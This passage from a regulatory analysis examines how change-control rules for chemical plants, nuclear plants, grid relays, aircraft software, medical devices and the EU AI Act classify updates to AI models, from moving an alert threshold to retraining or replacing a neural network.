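| ReliabilityFirst, 2024 | 1,843 | 133 | 7.22% | 17% |
| West, 2025 (sum of quarters) | 4,079 | 172 | 4.2% | 41% |
| Central (MRO), 2025 | 3,127 | 198 | 6.3% | 24% (summer only) |
| Texas, 2025 | – | – | 6.0% | about 25%, including logic and design |

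### What the counts leave out

These figures give misoperations as a share of operations, not of setting changes, so they don't measure the risk of changing a setting. The number of operations depends mostly on the weather. WECC reported its lowest rate ever, 3.4%, for the third quarter of 2025, but noted that some earlier quarters had fewer misoperations. The rate was low because the quarter had many operations.

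The regional reports don't give the number of changes companies made, so the risk of a change can't be calculated from them. Suppose western companies changed 1,000 relays in 2023 and 2,000 in 2024. The 55 and 88 errors would then be 5.5% and 4.4% of changes, so the process would have become safer even though the number of errors rose by 60%. If they changed 1,000 relays in both years, the error rate would have risen from 5.5% to 8.8%.

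Even this calculation assumes that errors show up in the year someone makes them. But a relay can hold a wrong setting for years before a fault of the right size in the right place reveals it, so some of the 88 errors in 2024 could date from long before.

The category also combines two opposite failures, in which an engineer either enters a bad new value or leaves an old value in place after the grid has changed. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) defines incorrect settings to include errors caused by inaccurate modelling, and inaccurate modelling could produce either failure. Tighter control over changes would reduce bad new values but could leave more outdated ones in service. The published totals don't show which failure is more common, although that would probably be the most useful information for someone deciding how freely to allow updates.

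The misoperation figures also leave out some mistakes made during updates, because WECC does not count a wrong trip as a misoperation if technicians are still working on site. NERC's *MIDAS In Depth Training* (2021) tells companies not to report operations started by control systems instead of protection systems. If an AI controller opened a breaker by mistake, the error might therefore be missing from these statistics.

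Better data on misoperations may be coming. Ndusorouwa reports that a NERC working group planned to publish its first annual analysis of them by the end of 2026, focused on incorrect settings and relay failures. The group was also considering a more detailed reporting form for 2028.

WECC's recommendations include using standard templates for settings, reviewing existing settings regularly, and having technicians compare the settings before and after maintenance. A relay's behavior also depends on its firmware, or built-in software. WECC advises companies to keep track of each relay's firmware and to test on the version they originally installed, because results from another version may not apply. NERC covers firmware changes in a separate cyber-security standard, CIP-010.

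### Switching between approved groups of settings

The relays described so far keep the same settings until someone changes them. Adaptive protection changes settings automatically as the grid changes. Engineers want it because one group of settings may not suit a network whose supply varies a lot over a day. Solar farms and batteries make the problem worse because their inverters supply much less fault current than a spinning generator of the same size.

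The more cautious form uses setting groups. A digital relay can store several complete groups of settings, and a signal, such as breaker position, determines which group is active. Engineers study each group in advance for the conditions in which it will be used.

Suppose two sources normally feed the lines in the earlier example, and the fault current drops from 2,000 A to 1,200 A when one is out of service. With the normal settings, the upstream relay would take 0.945 seconds to clear a fault if the downstream relay failed. Engineers could prepare a second group of settings that lowers the upstream TMS from 0.15 to 0.11. That cuts the backup time to 0.693 seconds and still leaves a margin of 0.309 seconds.

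The second group is safe only while the source is out. If the source returns and the relay fails to switch back, the margin at 2,000 A is just 0.174 seconds. Engineers approved every value, but the values are active at the wrong time. In practice, this mistake happens when technicians leave temporary test settings on a relay. WECC recorded about two testing errors a year from 2020 to 2023 and none in 2024, and suggests an alarm that sounds whenever a test group is active.

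Approving setting groups therefore means also approving the rule for switching between them and checking what happens if that rule fails. With four groups and four grid conditions, engineers have a manageable 16 combinations to study. But ten relays that each switch independently among four groups have more than a million, which is a strong reason to switch related relays together.

Utilities also use alternative settings to reduce the risk of wildfire. In 2021 Pacific Gas and Electric in California began using faster trip settings on lines in fire-prone areas, so that a line touching a tree loses power within about a tenth of a second. Relays that all trip this fast have little time to coordinate, so a minor fault can cut power to more customers. The company accepts these wider outages when the fire risk is high, but it would make little sense to accept them all year.

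### Computing settings as the grid changes

Setting groups become impractical if the grid has too many possible configurations. Ten lines that can each be in or out of service give 1,024 configurations, before counting changes in generation. The more ambitious form of adaptive protection computes new settings online. A central computer collects breaker positions and generator output, updates the short-circuit model, calculates settings that meet the required margins, and sends them to the relays.

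This is a kind of automated PRC-027 study, repeated every few minutes or hours instead of every few years. It could have caught a setting like the one at Beck before the load reached it. But reviewers have to approve the program that calculates the values, including what it does when a measurement is wrong or a message doesn't arrive, because they can no longer examine each value before it goes into service.

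Switching from one set of settings to another carries its own risk. Suppose the program speeds up both relays in the example, taking the downstream TMS from 0.10 to 0.07 and the upstream from 0.15 to 0.12. The old pair has a margin of 0.345 seconds at 2,000 A and the new pair 0.306, so both are acceptable. But if the upstream relay updates first, the margin is only 0.217 seconds until the downstream relay follows. If the communication link fails between the two updates, the margin could stay that low for hours. Updating the downstream relay first avoids the problem here, but with dozens of relays a safe order may be hard to find or may not exist.

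Machine learning could enter this process in at least three ways, each needing a different kind of approval. First, a model could propose settings for engineers to review. Ndusorouwa mentions research by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, on an AI tool that reads substation diagrams and develops relay settings. Such a tool might make subtle mistakes, and reviewers might come to trust it too much. But its output is still a list of named values, which an engineer can check with the same formulas and short-circuit model as any other proposal. The relay works as before, and engineers can check whether the margin is 0.30 seconds without inspecting the model's weights.

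A model could also choose from an approved list of setting groups that engineers have already studied. Because it could choose only from that list, engineers could calculate in advance how much harm each wrong choice would do. Retraining the model would change how often it chose wrongly without adding settings to the list.

The most radical proposals let a neural network decide when to trip. In 2020 Dongqi Wu and colleagues at Texas A&M University described a relay trained by reinforcement learning for distribution networks with many small generators. In simulations on two standard model networks, with 34 and 123 connection points, they reported that it failed less often than conventional overcurrent protection. Such a relay has no pickup current or time multiplier that determines when it trips, so the coordination check in the earlier example cannot be applied. Retraining could alter the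 relay's response to any fault, and engineers would have to test its timing against neighbouring relays again.

Simulated networks are also easier to work with than real ones, where sensors fail and the model of the network is often slightly wrong. In mid-2026 the industry was still at an early stage in using AI for protection. By July, according to Ndusorouwa, NERC's working group had held a brainstorming session on possible uses and set up a small team to write a short paper on them.

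## How existing rules classify updates to AI models

The change rules for chemical plants, nuclear plants and relay settings were not written for neural networks, so anyone who updates a model in one of these fields has to work out how rules about pipes, programs and trip points apply to it. The six updates to the reactor controller, from moving an alert threshold (A) to a supplier replacing the whole model (F), show which changes to an AI system the rules cover and which they don't.

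### Six updates under five rules

The example has to change a little from rule to rule, because no single machine comes under all of them:

- Under the US process-safety rule, the network controls the reactor's coolant flow, as before.
- Under IEC 61511, the network is part of the plant's safety instrumented system.
- Under 10 CFR 50.59, a similar network controls cooling water at a nuclear plant, and the plant's safety report describes that function.
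- Under the two NERC standards, a network in a transmission company's control centre chooses which approved group of settings the relays use, and warns operators about overloads.

Regulators have published little about cases like these, so the table gives the most natural reading of each text.

| Update | Process-safety rule | IEC 61511 | 10 CFR 50.59 | CIP-010-4 | PRC-027-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
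| A. Alert threshold | Change, short review | Modification, short review | Routine unless the safety report relies on the alert | Not in the baseline | Not covered |
| B. Sensor offset | Routine if a calibration procedure covers it | Routine if a calibration procedure covers it | Routine maintenance | Not in the baseline | Not covered unless it is a relay setting |
| C. Fine-tuning the last layer | Change | Modification, under IEC 61508-3 | Written evaluation, probably an amendment | Depends on packaging | Not covered |
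| D. Retraining all weights | Change | Modification, under IEC 61508-3 | Written evaluation, probably an amendment | Depends on packaging | Not covered |
| E. New input or architecture | Change | Modification, under IEC 61508-3 | Written evaluation, probably an amendment | Change if the program's version changes | Not covered |
| F. Supplier replaces the model | Change, if the plant finds out | Hard to reconcile with the standard | Written evaluation, probably an amendment | No change to the record on site | Not covered |

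The plant rules treat new weights as a modification, but the grid rules mostly don't, even though a badly retrained neural network could apply the wrong settings to many relays at once.

### When a new model looks like a replacement in kind

Under the process-safety rule, even moving the alert threshold is a change, because the attached guidance treats alarm changes as equipment changes. A plant could review the whole range from 0.75 to 0.90 once and write it into the operating procedures. Moving the threshold within that range would then arguably be normal operation, which amounts to a bounded-updates policy for this one setting.

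Fine-tuning and retraining are changes too, since the guidance lists revisions to computer programs. A retrained network can meet the old one's specification and still perform much worse in some conditions, so a manager could be wrong to treat it as a replacement in kind that needs no review, like a new pump built to the old specification. Suppose the specification allows an average error of 1 litre a minute over 10,000 test readings, measured against a trusted simulation. The old network averages 0.6 and the new one 0.5. But on 50 of those readings, which combine cold winter coolant with a high feed rate, the error has risen from 1 litre a minute to 12. Those 50 readings contribute only 0.06 to the average, so the test doesn't reveal the increase.

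The exemption for replacements in kind works for pumps because engineers can list the properties of a pump that matter. They can rarely do this for a neural network, so a cautious plant would state in its procedure that new weights never count as a replacement in kind.

If a supplier replaces a remotely hosted model, the employer still has to review the change. The rule doesn't require the supplier to announce the change, so the employer has to rely on its contract with the supplier to find out about it.

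### Whether weights are a program or a setting

Under IEC 61511, a device whose user can alter only a few settings faces lighter requirements than a program in a general-purpose language. A supplier could try to claim the lighter requirements for a neural network by describing it as a fixed program with 1,346 settings, because the code that runs the network multiplies and adds in the same order after every update.

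The argument fails because the standards define software to include data as well as programs. It also fails because the reason for the lighter treatment, that a technician can easily test a new limit, doesn't apply to a network. No short test shows what 1,346 new weights will do. It is more sensible to treat the network like a program written in C, which means following the longer standard, IEC 61508-3.

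IEC 61508 ranks safety functions by integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and each level requires a roughly tenfold lower chance of failure than the one below. A table in part 3 marks two design techniques, fault correction by artificial intelligence and dynamic reconfiguration, as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. A team that uses either technique at those levels has to justify it and agree the reasons with the safety assessor.

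This table is narrower than a general ban on AI in safety systems, although engineers sometimes cite it as one. Fault correction here means using AI to diagnose and respond to faults while the system runs, and dynamic reconfiguration means moving software off failed hardware onto hardware that still works. Neither term covers a neural network that engineers retrain offline and install during a shutdown. The table dates from the 2010 edition, which IEC has spent several years revising.

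ISO and IEC's 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, offers a more useful classification. Class I covers AI technology that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, which engineers can identify, and for Class III no known set of methods is enough. A small network with fixed weights might qualify for Class II. A network that keeps learning in service has a much weaker case, because the tests were done on a version that is no longer running. The two organisations have been developing a three-part specification, TS 22440, to turn the report's ideas into requirements.

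Most AI in chemical plants is outside the safety system, where IEC 61511 applies only indirectly. Engineers designing a safety system have to assume how often the ordinary controls will fail in a way that requires the safety system to act. If those controls don't meet IEC 61511 themselves, engineers may not assume a rate lower than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

Retraining can undermine that assumption even if the safety system is unchanged. Suppose the safety system fails on one demand in 100. If the coolant network fails dangerously once in 12 years, the plant can expect an accident about once in 1,200 years. If a retrained network fails dangerously once in two years, the plant can expect an accident about once in 200 years. The plant should therefore compare each new version's dangerous failure rate with the rate in its hazard analysis, although measuring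 the rate of such rare failures takes a lot of testing.

### New weights at a nuclear plant

New weights would change how the nuclear plant controls its cooling water, so the plant could not treat the update as trivial at the screening stage of 10 CFR 50.59. It would have to write an evaluation against the rule's eight criteria, at least two of which are difficult for a neural network.

One criterion is whether the likelihood of a malfunction rises more than minimally. Testing can determine this only roughly. If a network passes n independent tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure probability is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands would therefore take about 30,000 tests without a failure, all drawn from realistic conditions, and the plant would have to repeat them for each new version. The numerical test that the NRC proposed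 in July 2026 would not remove this problem, because a plant needs a failure probability to calculate the effect on core damage.

Another criterion concerns malfunctions whose result the safety report has not evaluated. Plants often have several redundant cooling channels so that one can fail without danger. If technicians install the same retrained network in all of them, one flaw can disable every channel at once, and a report that considered only single failures would not have evaluated that result.

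The rule can also apply to AI that never controls any equipment. For example, engineers might train a network to reproduce a slow-running accident simulation, and the NRC might approve it as a method of calculation for the safety analysis. Retraining the network would change the method, so the plant could do it without NRC approval only if the new results were conservative or essentially the same. The plant can check this by running both versions on the same cases.

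Nuclear regulators have so far worked mainly on general principles for AI. In 2024 the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published a joint paper that links the level of scrutiny an AI system needs to the consequences of a failure and to how much the system does without human involvement. Those considerations are reasonable, but a US plant can't use them to work out how to apply the eight criteria to a new set of weights.

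### Whether a file of weights belongs to the baseline

CIP-010 is NERC's cyber-security standard for changes to computer systems. It covers systems that could affect the high-voltage grid within about 15 minutes and that the owner has rated high or medium impact, along with some supporting equipment. It would probably cover a neural network that switches relay settings, but probably not one that forecasts next week's demand.

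Under the version now in force, CIP-010-4, the owner records a baseline configuration made up of five items:

1. the operating system, or the firmware if there is no separate operating system
2. commercial or open-source software that someone intentionally installed, with its version
3. custom software
4. network ports through which other devices can reach the system
5. security patches

NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-4* (2020) explains that a change to any of these triggers the change process. The list does not include configuration settings or data, so it does not cover the alert threshold or the sensor offset.

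It is less clear whether the baseline includes a model's weights. The argument for excluding them starts from NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024), which defines a cyber asset as a programmable device, including its "hardware, software, and data". If data is distinct from software, and the baseline lists only software, then the weights, as a file of numbers, are part of the device but not the baseline.

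The argument for including weights files relies on the third item, custom software. According to NERC, intentionally installed software that is neither commercial nor open-source could count as custom, such as scripts written for local use. MRO's *Standard Application Guide CIP-010-2 Requirement R1*, written for an earlier version of the standard with the same five items, goes further. It advises companies to consider tracking any script or program file in a supplier's package if someone has changed how it executes. A weights file doesn't fit this description exactly because it contains no instructions, but replacing it can change the program's decisions more than editing a script would.

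MRO lets companies choose their own definition of custom software, provided they document the definition and apply it consistently. Two companies could therefore install the same new weights in the same product, one with a change record and one without, and both could have a good case that they complied.

In practice the answer depends heavily on how the weights reach the device.

| How the new weights arrive | Does the baseline change? |
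|---|---|
| Inside a relay's new firmware | Yes, the firmware version changes |
| In a new release of a commercial program | Yes, the software version changes |
| As a separate file that the same program loads | Only if the company lists the file as custom software |
| On the supplier's own computers | No, because nothing on site changes |

The 1,346 numbers could be identical in all four cases. An engineer who wanted to avoid paperwork could move the weights from the program into a separate file, perhaps without realising that this also removes them from the change process.

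### What the grid reviews would check

Even when new weights do change the baseline, the required review concerns cyber security. The owner must authorise the change, identify beforehand which cyber-security controls it could affect, verify afterwards that those controls still work, and update the record within 30 days. For high-impact systems, the owner must also test the change first where that is technically feasible. The controls are set out in two other NERC standards, CIP-005 and CIP-007, and cover matters such as network access, passwords and malicious code. A retrained network could pass all these checks and still choose the wrong settings whenever a particular power station is out of service.

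Owners must verify the source and integrity of new firmware, commercial software and patches when the supplier provides a way to do so, but this duty does not extend to custom software. A company that classifies its model's weights as custom software must therefore authorise a new weights file but, oddly, need not confirm that it is genuine.

PRC-027, the coordination standard, does not fill the gap, because retraining the network changes only when each setting group is active and leaves the settings themselves the same. If the network instead calculated new pickup currents and time multipliers, each result would be a revised setting and would need a review under PRC-027.

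### How the next version of CIP-010 changes the test

In March 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, accepted a replacement, CIP-010-5, which becomes mandatory in 2028. FERC's order, *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), lets companies adopt it early, 6, 12 or 18 months after the order took effect. The order took effect on 26 May 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), so the first companies could have switched in late November.

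The new version drops the compulsory baseline and instead requires owners to authorise changes that "alter the behavior of one or more cyber security controls". NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024) says the old list suited programs installed on a particular machine but fits poorly when software moves automatically between servers. The list also omitted some important security settings, and the drafters thought a longer one would soon go out of date.

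The test for changed behaviour applies to security controls, such as firewalls and password policies, which new weights for the relay-switching network don't alter. NERC's *CIP-010-5* (2024), the final draft of the standard, lists software and firmware updates among the changes that may affect a control, so new weights would come under the standard mainly if they arrived as such an update. How they are packaged therefore still matters. NERC's new definitions count application containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, as software. Weights inside a container would be part of that software, while weights that the container loads from elsewhere might not be.

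Updates are harder to classify when the AI is itself a security control, such as a neural network that detects malicious traffic. The drafters' example of anti-malware software is a helpful comparison. Changing how the software receives updates or raises alerts needs authorisation, but regular updates to its signatures, the patterns it uses to recognise known threats, do not. A company would have a weak case for treating new weights as a larger signature update, because a new signature usually adds one pattern and leaves the others alone, whereas retraining can change the verdict on traffic that the old network judged correctly.

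Under the final draft, records that approve a system for automating changes also count as evidence of authorisation. A company could perhaps approve an automated retraining system once and let it install new weights every night. NERC's drafters had routine patching in mind, where this approach makes sense. A company that used it for a control model would have to decide for itself which tests each night's version must pass.

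*AI Change Management for Utilities*, by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a supplier's model update can change an AI tool's behaviour without changing the CIP-010 baseline. The consultancy sells advice on such matters, but its reading of the baseline matches the text of CIP-010. Its *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* reports that FERC staff, in their 2026 audit findings, described AI tools with capabilities that existing reviews had not assessed. NERC has started to check its cyber-security standards against new risks, including AI and cloud services, as Buchanan described in *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap* (2026).

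### Advice from security agencies

On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies in seven countries published the most prominent official guidance on AI in operational technology. The guidance is voluntary and does not override existing rules. The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because the models may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

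If AI only makes recommendations, they suggest putting those through the plant's existing change process. They urge more caution where AI directly influences control, since a problem can grow before operators notice it. If AI is "actively updating control logic", they advise using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state to create points where a person can intervene. This advice covers changes that AI makes to the plant's control program, but not changes that engineers make to the AI itself.

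The agencies mostly favour updating. They advise operators to keep refining their models with fresh plant data, to reduce false alarms and missed problems, and to validate the models in simulation before deployment. Their reason is drift, which they list among the main risks of AI in a plant. But they do not distinguish recalibration from retraining. Correcting the reactor's temperature offset and replacing all 1,346 weights would both count as refining the model, although the first can be checked with a reference thermometer and the second may need thousands of simulated runs.

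The agencies do recommend safeguards that would help with either kind of update. They advise operators to record a known good state, set safe operating bounds that can reveal drift or harmful model changes, and choose thresholds at which the plant reverts to conventional control. Operators buying a product are advised to find out where its AI models are hosted and to seek the ability to switch off AI features. The agencies also list what operators should demand from suppliers. The list includes disclosure of any sign that the AI can give improper advice, but it doesn't include advance notice of a new model version, so a plant with a remotely hosted controller is still exposed to update F.

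The agencies also note that current international AI standards mostly suit ordinary office IT. ISA (2025), the professional society for automation engineers, has called for "bright-line criteria" to guide regulators on AI in critical infrastructure, and distinguishes generative AI from older machine learning. The type of AI matters, but it would not determine how to classify an update, since engineers can retrain either kind.

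### Learned and learning models in aviation

Aviation regulators come closest to an explicit rule about weights. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates learned AI, which stays fixed in operation, from learning AI, which keeps changing. Engineers can test a learned model before it flies, but for a learning model they would also need a way to keep the safety evidence up to date as the model changes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models trained before approval and left learning in operation for later work. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more detailed AI specifications.

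Neither position rules out retraining on the ground. Engineers could collect a year of flight data, retrain the model and install a new fixed version, which would still be learned AI. The relevant rules are then aviation's rules for changing approved software.

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, defines a parameter data item as a set of data that influences a program's behaviour without modifying its executable code. Airlines and manufacturers use such files to adapt one program to different aircraft. A file of neural network weights seems to fit this definition. A team may verify the file separately from the program only if it meets certain conditions, one of which is that the team can verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. This is straightforward for a file holding an alert threshold, but nearly all of a neural network's behaviour comes from its weights,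 so verifying the file means verifying the network again.

A new version must also follow the rules for changes to an aircraft's approved design. The FAA classes a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness, and as major otherwise. The manufacturer can make a minor change with much less FAA involvement. Moving an advisory threshold within a range that engineers have already tested could well be minor. A retrained flight-control model would be hard to classify as minor, because the manufacturer would first have to show that the aircraft still behaves much the same across its whole operating envelope.

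## Approving future changes in advance

Under most of the rules described so far, an engineer proposes a change and somebody reviews it before it goes into service. A regulator can instead review a series of planned changes when it approves the first version of a system. Medical regulators have gone furthest with this approach for AI. Nuclear and aviation authorities adopted versions of it earlier for systems without AI.

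### The FDA's change control plans

In December 2022 the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The plan describes future changes and the tests each must pass. A manufacturer that follows its plan can make changes that would otherwise need a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how to write a plan for an AI device. The agency finalised this guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. In the FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), officials stressed that plans are optional.

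A plan has three parts. One of them, the description of modifications, lists each planned change in enough detail for someone to test it. The FDA recommends keeping the list short. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving results for a patient group that was scarce in the original data. The manufacturer must state how often it expects to make changes, whether a person or the software will install them, and whether every device will get the same version. For automatic updates, the FDA suggests limiting how far the software may change.

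The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers collecting data, retraining the model, evaluating its performance and installing the update. The manufacturer has to keep the test data separate from the training data and choose the pass marks beforehand. It should also compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version.

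Comparing each new version with the original prevents a gradual decline. Suppose a plan allows a new version to detect up to 2 percentage points fewer cases than the version it replaces. Five updates could each pass and together lower the detection rate from 95% to 85%. If every version must instead be no more than 2 points below the original, the rate cannot fall below 93%.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. The two relay engineers in the earlier example would have needed this kind of assessment, because each of their changes was safe alone, but the two were unsafe together. The manufacturer also has to consider the rest of the device, including any hardware the software drives.

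If a new version fails its tests, the manufacturer must record the failure and keep the version out of service. It may test again if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. The manufacturer generally needs a new application to change the plan, so it cannot just lower a pass mark that its model has missed. Departing from the plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it.

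### A ventilator model inside and outside its plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples resembles the advisory systems used in plants. A model recommends ventilator settings, and a healthcare provider enters them. The manufacturer had little data on patients with a particular condition when it trained the model. The manufacturer's plan allows it to retrain the model for those patients at individual sites, so that the recommended volumes of air per breath and per minute vary less.

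In the version that stays within the plan, the manufacturer collects the new data and retrains the model. It then checks the new model's recommendations against patients' outcomes and the rate of harmful events, using the pass marks in the protocol. The model passes, so the manufacturer installs it at the relevant sites and updates the instructions. The manufacturer keeps a record of the change but does not need to submit a new application.

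In the other version, the manufacturer retrains the same model for the same patients but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The reference standard is the method for deciding which answers are correct, so changing it changes what the pass mark means. The manufacturer therefore needs a new application, even though the plan lists this modification.

An improvement can also fall outside a plan. In another of the agency's examples, a manufacturer retrains a hospital monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable, and finds that the new model can predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer must apply again before advertising this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

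### How manufacturers have used the plans

In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) examined the public summaries of all 168 such devices authorised in 2024. They found plans for future changes in only 28 (16.7%), 15 of which were radiology products. The count could miss plans that the summaries left out.

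In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues studied how widely manufacturers use these plans. They found that most manufacturers of AI devices do not use them and called this a missed opportunity to improve performance, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026).

Outsiders would often struggle to judge whether an update had improved a device, because many devices have no public baseline for comparison. Only 49 of the 168 summaries that Almarie and colleagues read gave both the share of true cases the device detects and the share of healthy cases it correctly clears.

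The manufacturer of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, has described an update in more detail. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the developers checked that the new version was not meaningfully worse for particular groups of patients. This shows that a manufacturer can retrain a diagnostic model under a plan, but one success is weak evidence of how often bad versions get through under such plans.

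Experience so far also comes mostly from moderate-risk devices. All 168 devices in the 2024 study were in the middle of the FDA's three risk classes. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, only 21 of the 1,614 entries on the agency's list of AI devices by September 2026 had gone through its most demanding approval route. Early plans also covered updates that manufacturers released, rather than devices that kept learning in use. Healthcare Dive reported that the FDA had authorised no adaptive AI devices by November 2024.

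### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a similar exemption that applies beyond medicine. A supplier of a "high-risk" AI system must assess it against the Act's requirements before selling it, and any substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

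Recital 128, in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may require reassessment. Under Article 43(4), however, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are not substantial modifications if the supplier determined them in advance, covered them in the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. A model that engineers retrain offline once a year might not count as continuing to learn, but planned retraining could still avoid reassessment because Article 3(23) excludes planned changes from the definition of a substantial modification.

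The Act gives much less detail than the FDA about what a plan must contain. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how precisely suppliers must define the permitted changes. A supplier might write only that it will retrain the model every year on recent data, or it might also specify the data, the tests and the pass marks. This matters especially for critical infrastructure, where suppliers generally carry out the assessment themselves. A supplier could write a vague plan and accept it itself, although the authorities could challenge it later.

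These rules do not yet apply to high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For uses listed in the Act, including critical infrastructure, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

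The same regulation narrowed the term "safety component", which determines whether AI in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water is high-risk. According to its preamble, an AI system has a safety function if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for purposes such as automation or performance optimisation do not have one.

Suppose a water company uses one neural network to run its pumps on less electricity and another to shut them down when the pressure becomes dangerous. Only the second has a safety function in this sense, but a badly retrained version of the first could also burst a main. The Act's original definition also covered components whose failure would endanger people or property. If suppliers' descriptions carry more weight, a controller's classification could depend on whether its supplier sells it to save energy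 or to prevent accidents.

### Where the line between updates remains unclear

In June 2026, shortly before the amendment became law, the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE) concluded in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that the Act leaves considerable room for interpretation about when an update becomes a substantial modification. The paper's examples include an employer who retrains a recruitment model on the latest year's applications, and one who only lowers the score needed to reach the shortlist. The second employer uses the supplier's configuration screen and changes no code or training data, but the risks to applicants may still change. The legal test therefore depends on the effect of a change and on whether the first assessment covered that change, rather than on whether it alters settings or weights.

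CERRE also describes a hospital where one model rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first model's supplier recalibrates it under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate. The ratings now mean something slightly different, so the alarm model may perform worse even though it hasn't changed. A plant could have the same problem if it retrained a model that another controller relies on for temperature estimates.

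CERRE suggests that regulators consider periodically reassessing whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, so that the changes don't add up unnoticed. It otherwise wants routine updates to stay outside the reassessment rules so that suppliers aren't discouraged from improving their systems. CERRE's corporate members, including Apple and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the series of papers and would benefit from lighter rules, though the suggested reassessment would add work for them.

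Change control plans may also suit some kinds of AI badly because suppliers have to foresee the changes. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, EU medical device law currently gives manufacturers a reason to sell models that never change. The reform would introduce change control plans, but only for changes that manufacturers can anticipate when applying for approval, and anticipating them is often impossible for innovative AI.

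### Machinery that changes its own behaviour

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, deals more directly with industrial equipment. It requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" before they are sold, whereas manufacturers can assess many other products themselves. The July 2026 regulation also amended this law.

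As adopted in 2023, the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to define the limits of safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither operators nor the machine may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. When safety software is installed after sale, manufacturers must keep a record of the version for five years. These requirements are close to a bounded-updates policy, except that they prohibit hazardous changes without listing the permitted ones.

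Lawyers and manufacturers disagree about whether "self-evolving" covers a locked model. Suppose a neural network whose weights stay fixed after sale stops a robot arm when a person comes too close. On the narrow reading, the network is not self-evolving because it no longer changes. The drafting history supports this reading, since the European Commission's original proposal covered AI safety systems in general and legislators replaced that wording with the narrower phrase.

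On the broad reading, the network's behaviour evolved from data during training instead of coming from rules a programmer wrote. A locked network can also be as hard to inspect as one that is still learning, so the reasons for independent assessment apply to both.

The narrow reading fits the words better, but it could have an odd result. A manufacturer that retrained the robot's network every month and installed each new version by hand might avoid the special assessment, while one whose robot made tiny adjustments to its own weights would need it, even if that network changed much less over a year.

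### Recalculating the limits of a reactor core

The nuclear industry has a much older way to approve changes in advance. US reactors typically shut down every 18 to 24 months to replace about a third of their fuel. The new core produces heat in a slightly different pattern, so some of its operating limits change. These limits used to be part of the plant's licence, so the plant often needed an amendment just to update the numbers.

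In Generic Letter 88-16, issued in 1988, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let plants move limits that change with each new reactor core out of the licence and into a separate core operating limits report. The licence lists the approved methods for calculating the limits and requires the results to satisfy the plant's safety analysis. The plant recalculates the limits for each core and sends the report to the NRC, but does not have to wait for approval.

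Suppose the average fuel rod produces 18 kilowatts per metre, and the analysis shows that the fuel would survive a loss of coolant as long as no point exceeded 45. The hottest point may then produce at most 2.5 times the average. For the next core, the same method might give a maximum of 43.2 kilowatts per metre, so the plant would lower the limit to 2.4 times the average. The method and the maximum safe temperature of the fuel's metal cladding would stay the same.

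This arrangement shows that a regulator can approve a procedure without seeing each result, even where an accident could be catastrophic. However, the procedure is a calculation based on well-understood physics, and it produces a short list of named limits that another engineer can recalculate. Staff also measure how heat is distributed in the new core once it is running. A plant generally needs the NRC's approval to use a different method, under the licence or under 10 CFR 50.59.

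### Software that airlines may change

DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, allows user-modifiable software, which an airline can change without going back to the manufacturer or the aviation authority. Such software might contain a table of messages for maintenance crews. The original approval defines which part the airline may modify and how.

The manufacturer must show that changes to this part of the software cannot reduce safety margins, add to the crew's workload or interfere with the rest of the software. The airline may make changes only by the approved means, and it becomes responsible for checking those changes. A neural network that suggested which aircraft parts to inspect first might qualify if mechanics still did every required inspection. A network that moved the aircraft's control surfaces would not, because new weights could directly affect safety.

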